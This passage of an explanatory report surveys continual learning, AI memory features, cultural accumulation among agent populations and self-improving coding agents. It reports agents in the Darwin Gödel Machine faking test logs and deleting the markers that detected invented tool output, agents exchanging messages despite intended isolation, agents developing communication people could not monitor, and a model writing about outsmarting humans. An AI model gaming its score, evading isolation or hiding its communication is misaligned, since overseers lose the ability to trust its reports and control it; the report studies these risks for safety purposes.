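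Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has done the experiment. If the model clearly failed, that would support his view that deep understanding has to be in the weights. If it mastered the first few chapters, and a model with more layers got further, the limit would seem more a matter of degree.

### Notes and retrieved memory

An AI system can keep a lesson by writing it down as text, which software stores outside the model. When a new task begins, the software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model's weights don't change, so it has to interpret the passages again each time.

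In 2024, ChatGPT began letting users save particular details for later conversations, and in 2025 it began to refer to previous chats (Arora, 2026, *ChatGPT can now remember better*). In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a background process that organizes information from many conversations and updates details that have changed. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that memory lets a conversation start from shared context "rather than from scratch". Kulveit's check would now often give a different result, at least for facts the system had saved.

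In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, its score for following users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and its score on information that changes over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These scores show better memory, but not that ChatGPT becomes more skilled with experience.

Better recall could still matter a great deal for building on earlier work. If a task requires five facts and the system has the same independent chance of recalling each, it would recall all five 14 per cent of the time when that chance is 67.9 per cent, and 39 per cent of the time when it is 82.8 per cent.

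Anthropic's memory feature for agents is aimed more directly at skill. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reviews an agent's past sessions and saved memories, looks for patterns in them and revises the memories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) adds that the process can identify recurring mistakes. For example, the process might give a note to an agent that keeps running a company's software tests before starting the database, telling it to start the database first. If later reviews refined that note, the agent would pass all three of this report's tests on a small scale. Anthropic's description of the feature's purpose is not evidence of how much agents gain from it.

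Measuring that gain requires separating what an agent learned from what it could already do. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, presents a benchmark, Continual Learning Bench, in his talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026). It measures initial ability and improvement separately, then checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes.

Suppose one agent answers 80 per cent of database questions correctly throughout a long series, while another improves from 50 to 70 per cent. The first has the higher average, but only the second has improved with experience. If someone then renames the database's columns, the notes that helped the second agent may start to mislead it.

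In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) considers most current solutions incomplete because they provide a single step of learning that does not accumulate. A model that looks up a document may answer one question better without being better prepared for the next. A system that can rewrite its notes comes closer to cumulative learning, but Chan thinks such notes are still much less rich than the brain's memory. She expects progress soon.

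### Weight updates during use

A system can also keep learning by changing its weights while people use it. Software collects users' corrections or the results of finished tasks, turns them into training examples or rewards, and uses them to train the system further by gradient descent. Cursor has updated its coding model, Composer, from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Such updates were still unusual in January 2026, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models.

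One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. The same weights support many skills, so training a model on one company's code might make its French worse. It could also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, because its safety training isn't stored in a separate set of weights. Chan thinks forgetting is less of a problem in large models, which have more room for new learning. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in data from earlier training, or by using LoRA, which confines the changes to a small set of extra weights.

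Researchers are looking for quicker and more precise ways to update a model's weights. One of Byrnes's commenters points to Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI that trains a second network to produce the extra weights almost at once instead of through a long training run. Byrnes does not regard this as continual learning in his sense. Chan's later talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, presents tests of the idea that a model can first identify its task from the input, which would help make changes to the weights more targeted.

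If developers choose the data and rewards for weight updates during use, those updates are a continuation of the developers' training process, not an inner loop. Developers can still supervise them. The updates become more like a person's learning when the system decides which experiences to learn from, and more so if it creates its own training data.

### A lifetime or only a working memory

Whether forgotten conversations are a serious waste depends on which part of an AI system's history corresponds to a human life. A critic who debated Pope compares pretraining to evolution and the context window, the text a model can process at once, to a lifetime. Training shapes how the model interprets its input, and the model then learns about its particular circumstances from that input.

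On this reading, the end of a conversation corresponds to death, lasting memory corresponds to culture, and AI development has the flaw that Pope attributes to evolution. Suppose an AI service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a lesson worth keeping. Without lasting memory, the service would lose 3.65 million lessons a year. The true loss could be much smaller, though, because many of these lessons might be repeats or easy for the model to work out again.

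Byrnes compares the whole training run to a lifetime instead. The context window is then only working memory, which holds information briefly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories, including their education, but cannot form new ones. If this comparison is right, AI systems keep most of what they have learned, as Pope says.

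If the context window is like working memory, models lack the ability to form new long-term memories. People needed that ability to build science, so a developer who supplied it might still see very rapid progress. The size of the jump would depend more on how well the new learning method works, whereas if the context window is like a lifetime, it would depend on how much useful learning current systems discard.

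Training a model's weights doesn't perfectly match either evolution or learning within a lifetime. Pretraining is a poor match for evolution because it stores facts in the weights, such as the capitals of countries, that no animal inherits in its genes. But an RL² agent can learn its way around a new maze without changing its weights, and animals do that kind of learning during their lives.

Motives are also harder to trace to one phase in AI than in animals. Pope's critic observes that training mixes a model's knowledge of the world with whatever guides its behaviour, whereas evolution built innate rewards before any individual began to learn. A model's wants could keep developing after training if its context window is like a lifetime, but if the window is only like working memory, developers can examine most of those wants before release. Lasting memory makes it less certain that they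 can. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a model's conclusions about its goals used to disappear at the end of the session, but a system with memory can save them and act on them later.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The test results stay relevant because people use the same model that the testers examined. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe what changes when a system continues to learn. Its answer y to a question x comes from a probability distribution

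p(y | z, x)

where z is the system's internal state, including its weights and memories. In a frozen system z never changes. In a learning system z depends on everything that has happened to it, so the same question can get different answers from copies with different histories. Tests before release mainly examine the starting state.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. When testers ask it to write malicious software, it refuses. After release, some users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals with good reasons for asking. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it may learn to usually give way when someone objects. Its refusals would then weaken even though no one attacked it, and the original test results would no longer describe its behavior.

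Written memories are easier to correct than a model's weights. A developer can read a harmful note and delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Written memories still make testing harder once they cover months of work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that testers could invent a large collection of memories but would struggle to reproduce the long chains of cause and effect that develop in real use.

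Retesting the system after every change would be very expensive. In one of Chan's scenarios, each Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates once a minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. A model that learns from frequent tests may also get better at passing them without becoming safer.

Chan suggests checks that need fewer resources, such as classifiers that monitor a model while people use it. Testers can also check that the model's behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. Chan doubts that these checks would be enough on their own.

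Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system might develop before it is released. Testers would put copies through many simulated histories with different users and tasks, pausing the learning at regular intervals to measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system in use will change, ideally early enough for someone to intervene.

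Small differences could make such predictions unreliable. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubled in each session, a difference of one part in a million would grow about a millionfold in 20 sessions. Simulations could also miss rare outcomes. If one history in 1,000 leads to dangerous behaviour, a test of 300 simulated histories would miss it 74 per cent of the time, yet about 1,000 of a million users' copies would develop it. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not claim that AI systems behave this way, but they want researchers to find out by studying the learning systems already in use.

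Filters on a model's outputs may not provide enough protection. They can catch plainly harmful answers, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that they may miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late. They suggest that developers limit how much a system can learn before its behaviour becomes hard to predict, and pause or reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer forecast that behaviour reliably. This gives developers an advantage over natural selection, which could never return a person to an earlier state. But undoing a month of learning would also remove the useful things a customer had taught the system, and companies may be reluctant to do that unless the danger is obvious.

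## Whether groups of AI agents build on one another's discoveries

An agent's saved notes are more useful if other agents can copy them, improve them and pass them on. AI would then have something like the culture that Pope thinks set off the human surge. Developers already build shared stores of this kind. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that records how agents belonging to many users carry out their tasks. A central program uses the records to revise a library of *skills*, written instructions for particular kinds of task, and every agent receives the new versions. Such a library spreads knowledge, but it may not make the group better at making new discoveries.

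### What an experiment has to show

To show that culture is accumulating, researchers need later generations to beat both earlier ones and a lone learner. The comparison with a lone learner is difficult to make in people, because nobody can practise for ten lifetimes, but researchers can give an AI learner as much practice as they like. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, express the condition roughly as

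R(generation G after T steps) > R(single learner after G × T steps)

Here R is the score on the task, T is the amount of practice each generation gets, and G is the number of generations. If each generation practises for 100 hours, the fifth generation has to score higher than a lone learner who has practised for 500 hours.

A group can also do better than a single learner just by making several separate attempts. If one learner has a 20 per cent chance of finding a good method, five learners have a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it, even if they never communicate. A stricter experiment therefore compares agents that can learn from one another with the same number of isolated agents, using the same total amount of computing.

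Without these comparisons, a study can still show *transmission* (information passing from one agent to another) or *convention* (agents settling on the same behaviour), but both can happen without any agent becoming more capable.

### Learners that watch their predecessors

In 2023 Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to learn from an expert in a simulated three-dimensional world, where they had to visit several goals in the right order. Knowledge passed only once, from the expert to a student. Cook and colleagues had agents pass knowledge on over several generations, using three small tasks. In one, agents guess a hidden string of digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for a mistake. In another, they look for goals in the right order on a grid of 49 squares, seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they look for a short route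 through several cities without being told where all the cities are.

In one version of the experiment, agents learn in context, as the RL² agents of Duan and colleagues did. Each agent gets K tries at a task, numbered from k = 0. During each try, it can see its predecessor at any given moment with probability

p = 1 − k/(K − 1)

With four tries, the probability falls from 100 per cent to 67, 33 and then zero. The agent must therefore act alone on its last try, and the next generation watches it repeat what it did on that try.

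The agents first had to learn how to learn from others. During earlier training, but not in the final test, they shared the world with an "oracle", a program that had access to the answer but sometimes made mistakes. On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate oracle later built less on one another's discoveries, probably because they had relied on copying and learned little about exploring. Agents trained with a very unreliable oracle also did badly, because watching it had taught them little.

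In the other version, agents learn by changing their weights. Each generation starts with random weights and trains alongside its predecessor, which it sees less and less often. It gets no reward for imitation, so it copies its predecessor only if copying helps it score.

Cook and colleagues report that the accumulating agents beat single learners with the same total experience on every task. When agents learned by updating their weights, they needed only one round of inheritance on the digit task to beat a single training run as long as five generations. On the route task they needed two generations, and later generations improved little. In the in-context version of the route task, the single learner meant to use the full amount of experience made no meaningful progress in training, so beating it is weak evidence that accumulation helps.

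A single learner tends to settle early on a mediocre approach, whereas each new generation starts afresh with a better example to watch. The researchers tested the effect of the fresh start by periodically resetting the last layers of a single learner's network on the digit task. Resetting improved its score, but combining resets with inheritance worked better than either alone. Some of the benefit of generations therefore came from fixing a weakness in the single learner, and some from watching predecessors.

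This is the clearest evidence of accumulation among artificial learners, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard. Each generation had between three and eight members, and all of them practised for the full period, but the formula counts only one member's practice. The tasks are also tiny. The digit string has at most 24 digits, and once an agent knows them all, its successors have nothing left to discover.

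### Retelling, naming and giving

One language model's output can be another's input, so language models can pass on information without special training. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when models do this repeatedly. Each chain started with one of 20 texts written by people. A model rephrased the text, continued it or wrote a new text inspired by it, and a fresh copy of the model then did the same task with the result, for 50 steps. The 20 texts, three tasks, six models and five repetitions made 1,800 chains.

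The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They found that a straight line described how a property at the end of a chain depended on its value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains pull every text towards the value I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an *attractor*. For example, if I is 6 and s is 0.5, the attractor is 12. Texts with difficulty scores of 8 and 20 would score 10 and 16 after one chain, and 11 and 14 after two.

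Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, and looser instructions generally produced a stronger pull. A single step often didn't predict the outcome well. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral-7B seemed less toxic than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was much less toxic. The experiment shows that texts drift as they are passed along, but nothing in it favoured better texts, so there was no improvement to accumulate. A useful discovery passed along such a chain might lose its unusual details, although the researchers didn't test this.

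Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied social conventions instead. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each agent to pick one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

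Groups settled on some letters more often than others even when single agents had no initial preference, so testing agents one at a time would have missed the bias. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 51 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is close enough to half to be chance. But they reacted differently to failure with each letter. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter, the share choosing M had reached 56 per cent, and agreement then increased its lead.

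Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. These agents overturned the convention once they made up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. This matters for safety because a few faulty or hostile agents might change how a large group behaves. But agreeing on a letter does not make a population more capable, because no letter is better than another.

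*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests whether agents become more generous over generations. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the agents are paired, and one member of each pair can give some of its units to the other, who receives double the amount. Everyone ends up richer if all of them give generously, but an individual can do better by keeping its units while others give. After 12 rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

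Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on average, doing so in three of its five runs. Agents in those runs gave away 50 to 54 per cent in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs that did not improve. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, although five runs are too few to establish one. GPT-4o's scores fell slightly in every run. Strategies also became more elaborate, but the additions were not always useful. One of Claude's later strategies included extra generosity in the final rounds, although agents never knew how many rounds there would be.

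Claude's later generations did better than its earlier ones, but the experiment did not compare them with a single agent that had the same total experience, which might have done as well by revising its strategy nine times. Newer models have not made cooperation easy to sustain, either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports on strategies from three of them under cultural evolution in three games. In one setting, groups of four scored 67 to 83 per cent for collective welfare, while groups of 64 scored 19 to 26 per cent. Larger groups preserve skills better in Henrich's model, but here size seems to have made cooperation harder.

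### Selection on agents' instructions

Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude improved simply because new agents tended to make any strategy they read more generous, whether or not generosity had succeeded. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this kind of bias.

The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 long arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Another charged 1 unit for each token, so an agent lost money if it used more than 100 tokens on an answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt,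 software replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know the rules of the market. In the control version, software removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen agents.

The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds:

| Version | Correct answers, first and last rounds | Tokens per answer, first and last rounds |
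|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| No selection | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

Without any selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half the rise in the market that punished mistakes. With only ten runs, this rise could be chance, but it suggests that a model asked to rewrite a prompt tends to make the prompt better at producing careful answers. Selection probably accounts for much of the remaining gain in the market, since final accuracy was 94 per cent with selection and 67 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference.

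Although nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers, accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working used fewer tokens and also made more mistakes. This is a small example of the second evolutionary search Kulveit describes, which favours whatever gets copied. Each agent ran the same unchanged model, so checking the model's training would not have revealed the problem.

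The market that punished mistakes passes half the test for accumulation, since its later agents did better than its earlier ones. But Pilgrim and colleagues did not compare the market with a single agent that tried as many prompts. Much of the gain also seems to have come from prompts that led the model to write out more steps, which it could already do.

### Copying skills on an equal budget

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) made the stricter comparison. In its first experiment, groups of ten agents spent 100 rounds choosing among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Agents in some groups could look at another agent's latest choice and payoff before choosing, while those in other groups could not. Every agent had 4,096 tokens per round for both deciding and acting.

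Agents following a simple hand-written rule earned more when they could watch others, so there was something useful to learn. Agents running three language models did not earn more by watching others at equal cost. Copying often helped the individual agent: with GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option had a higher average payoff than the best option the agent had found for itself in 93 per cent of comparable cases. But the population then tried far fewer options, so it was less likely to find better ones. Agents running Qwen3-14B sometimes used up their tokens while deciding whether and whom to watch, and they completed a choice in only 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent for isolated agents.

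The researchers tried reserving tokens for acting and, separately, making agents explore alone in some rounds. Each measure fixed the problem it targeted, but neither gave the social populations a reliable advantage. Similarly, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe copiers who end up no better off than lone learners.

In a second experiment, agents could also improve what they copied. Populations of five agents wrote skill files for a test in which each answer has to follow several instructions at once. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, test one, leave its files alone or, in the social populations, copy another agent's. The table compares social and isolated agents, with standard errors after the ± signs:

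| Result | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of social agents at equal cost, in percentage points | 0.14 ± 0.35 | 0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Final skills with a history of revision, copying and further revision | 83% | 57% |
| Separate first revisions behind the five final skills, social agents | 1 | 2.3 |
| Separate first revisions behind the five final skills, isolated agents | 4.8 | 5 |

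Most of the final skills had passed from one agent to another and changed along the way, so the agents were clearly building on one another's work. But neither population did reliably better than isolated agents at the same cost. Copying also reduced the variety of skills. With GPT-OSS, all five final skills usually descended from a single early revision.

Copying still had some benefits. GLM agents that copied found good skills sooner, although the isolated agents nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS used a third fewer tokens for learning, partly because an agent that copied a skill did not have to test it on 100 examples. When the researchers allowed each GLM agent only four looks at other agents' skills, spreading them over the whole run produced final scores 2.4 points higher than using them all in the first ten rounds, when the other agents had had less time to produce skills worth copying.

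The strongest sign of accumulation came when Jha and colleagues replaced the language models' decisions about when to copy with a random choice between revising an agent's own skills and copying another agent's. Under this rule, populations running GLM scored 1.6 points higher than isolated agents using the same revision software at equal cost. The difference was statistically significant before any correction for the number of comparisons. It suggests that the models' main weakness was poor judgement about when to copy, which developers might be able to improve through training. The experiment used fairly small, cheap models, and every agent in a population ran the same one, so stronger or more varied groups could do better.

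Variety seems to help in *MultiEvoSkill* (2026), where four different models propose improvements to shared skills. On a test of using software tools, the full panel scored 53.9. Removing GPT-5.6 Luna cut the score to 27.7, while removing any one of the others lowered it by 2 to 10 points. This does not show that exchange between the models helped, because Luna alone, with the whole panel's budget, might have done just as well.

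*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) also found poor exploration, in groups of language-model agents searching for the highest payoff on an unfamiliar landscape. The better of two versions of the agents came close to the peak in 62 to 76 per cent of games. Agents using a standard statistical search method succeeded more often after five rounds than the language models did after 15. The pattern of connections between agents mattered much less than how they searched.

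### Agent societies and message boards

Other researchers have looked for culture in larger and less controlled groups. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a simulated world extended one another's creations and formed institutions, and calls the result cumulative culture. This happened only when the population could survive, agents did not have too much to keep track of, and earlier creations remained available. Under other conditions, societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. When agents keep extending one another's creations, that is good evidence that they reuse earlier work, but weaker evidence that their abilities are growing, because adding rules to a rulebook, for example, does not necessarily improve it.

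*GlossoGen* (2026) studies groups of agents that develop new ways of communicating, and concludes from how the agents pass these on that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture. The agents that copied skill files showed that models can have these ingredients without accumulating discoveries. A more immediate concern is that agents sometimes developed communication that people could not monitor, even though nothing had rewarded them for hiding it. If agents accumulated discoveries in such a language, developers would find it harder to supervise what the agents were building.

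Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote, offers evidence from outside the laboratory, although people dispute how many of the posts come from agents acting alone. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the same statistical patterns on Moltbook as in human online communities. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds "interaction without influence": agents took little notice of feedback or of the agents they talked to, and the community had no shared memory. The activity on a network of agents can therefore resemble that of a human community even when hardly any learning takes place.

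According to Jha and colleagues, OpenAI centrally directed roughly 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even a correct solution would not show how much the agents gained from one another's findings, because separate attempts using the same computing power might also have succeeded.

AI agents can exchange information on a large scale even when developers try to prevent it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. METR also concluded that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information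 for the group.

This is strong evidence that current agents can find a way to communicate, divide work and use one another's results. It goes further than Moltbook, because the messages clearly changed what other agents did. But it isn't evidence of accumulation by Cook's test, because the activity lasted only a few days and there was no comparison group of isolated agents with the same total computing power. Just as ten people can lift a car together, many agents working on parts of one problem can achieve what a single agent cannot, even if none of the agents passes on a skill that later agents improve.

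## AI systems that set their own tasks, rewards and research

In most of the experiments on groups of agents, people chose the tasks and how to score them. In *agentic self-training*, the AI system produces some of its own tasks, training data or rewards and then learns from the results. One of Pope's two routes to rapid progress depends on an AI finding its own training data, and the other on AI systems doing AI research. How independent such a process is depends on who sets the tasks, who scores the results, what the system keeps and where a person can step in.

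### A game with a perfect score

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It needed no human games because the rules determine who wins. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so it never ran out of suitable practice. The rules also limited it to legal moves, so however strong it became, it could not discover a way of winning that its developers would refuse to count. Human learners had neither a perfect measure of success nor a fixed set of moves.

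### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied self-play to programming. One language model both writes the tasks and solves them:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short Python program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The software discards the task if the program fails, uses forbidden packages or gives two different results.
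3. The software hides part of the task. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. The model attempts the task, and Python checks its answers.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights for both writing and solving.

The only task the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. For solving a task, the model earns 1 if it is right. For writing one, it earns a reward that depends on s, the proportion of attempts that succeed:

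r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward for setting a task is 0.5 if four of eight attempts succeed, and 0.875 if only one does. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest rewards to tasks the model can barely solve. Python can check whether an answer is right but not whether the task was worth doing, so a task the model can pass only by guessing would also earn a high reward. An example is predicting a number from 0 to 7 at the end of a calculation too long for the model to follow.

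The table compares the best version with a model trained on problems that people had chosen:

| Model, with 7 billion weights | Problems chosen by people | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after self-play | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best earlier model (ORZ) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The gain in mathematics is striking because the model practised only on code. But ORZ started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, not the coding version. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero averaged only 46.8, so self-written exercises did slightly worse than human-chosen ones in the fairest comparison. Training the model to write better tasks also helped less than one might expect. When the researchers trained it only to solve tasks and prompted it to write them, it still averaged 45.4.

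The "zero" in the name excludes pretraining, during which the model had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. Larger models gained more from self-play. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. This suggests that the method depends heavily on what the model already knows.

Zhao and colleagues also reported what they call an "uh-oh moment". While reasoning, a version built on Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such worrying passages and concluded that these systems still need oversight. The passages are weak evidence that the model's motives changed, since a model can write a sinister sentence without acting on it. But the training did nothing to discourage such passages, because Python checks only the answer.

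### Models that write their own training data or code

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method that trains a model to teach itself. In one test, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which might be a list of facts that follow from the passage. The model then trains on the self-edit and answers questions without seeing the passage again. Self-edits that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write more useful ones. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, and the model's own data worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

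In SEAL, as in MAML and RL², an outer loop rewards an inner loop for learning well, but SEAL writes the inner loop's results into the weights, where they can last. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, whereas SEAL's can specify only training data and a few training settings.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the software around a language model and leaves the model's weights alone. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help, but it replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of the language model, some tools and the code that controls how the model uses them. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few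 offspring. That agent studies logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The archive keeps every copy that still works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it, so choosing the best of many trials had somewhat inflated that score.

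Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent did all the rewriting. It improved early and then levelled off, which suggests that better agents made better improvements. The gains also carried over to other settings. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent. This is stronger evidence of accumulation than most of the studies of agent groups provide, although a run took about two weeks and the frozen model limited how much the agents could improve.

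| System | Who sets the tasks | What scores the results | What the system keeps | Where people can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The system, as its own opponent | The rules of the game | Weights | Between training updates |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within three types chosen by researchers | Python | Weights and a store of past tasks | Between training updates |
| SEAL | Researchers | Questions with known answers | Weights | Before each self-edit takes effect |
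| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers set the tests, and agents choose what to change | Software tests | An archive of code | At any change, by inspecting or reversing it |

Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, much as natural selection does. In the original system, researchers fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

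### When an agent can reach its own score

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes cheated. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of software tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

The researchers tried to use self-improvement to stop agents from making up tool output. Their software added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model was inventing the output. Agents scored up to 2 for avoiding such inventions. One agent reached 2 after two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this. Selection by score alone would have favored it over another agent that scored 1.67 by actually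 reducing the problem.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught it because the archive records every change. AlphaZero couldn't cheat this way, since no legal move changes the rules of Go. An agent that can edit code may be able to edit part of whatever measures it, and it gets better at this as its coding improves. This is a small example of Byrnes's self-generated distribution shift, because the agent's growing ability gave it a way to score well that the designers had not intended.

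### Whether practice takes a model beyond its starting point

An inner loop matters less if it only brings out abilities the outer loop already supplied. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers did only this. The trained models used lines of reasoning that the original model could already produce, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on.

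Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, which gives it an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 50 per cent, the model becomes far more useful but can't solve anything new. The same training might also lower its success rate on another problem from 1 per cent to zero, removing an ability that nobody had noticed.

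By contrast, the paper found that distillation from another model could add new ways of reasoning, which fits Pope's emphasis on learning from others better than it fits solitary practice. But the paper tested six training methods from around early 2025, and it attributes the limit to those methods rather than to reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the problems come in a suitable order. AlphaZero started with random play and became superhuman, so there is no general barrier. A language model has far more possible answers to choose from, so it may need either far more practice or better-chosen steps.

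### When the model is also the judge

Without a verifier, a model can judge its own answers, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024). Zhao and colleagues warn that learned judges are easy to exploit and unreliable for reasoning tasks, so they used Python to check answers instead.

Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, more of the answers it accepts will be wrong as questions get harder, because fewer of the model's answers will be sound. Suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of sound answers and 10 per cent of unsound ones. If a fifth of the model's answers are sound, about 30 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 2 per cent are sound, 84 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, and the model would train mostly on mistakes. Byrnes may be right that judgement can improve without outside checks, but to prevent this it would have to improve faster than the problems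 got harder.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why human reviewers may not solve this. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. Copies of a model share weights and training, so several copies asked to check an answer may all make the same mistake.

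### Whether good behaviour survives the loop

A loop that scores only ability does not select for a model's other good qualities. If each change to an agent's code has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard that the tests don't cover, there is a 55 per cent chance that the safeguard will have broken after 80 changes, even though none of them was meant to break it.

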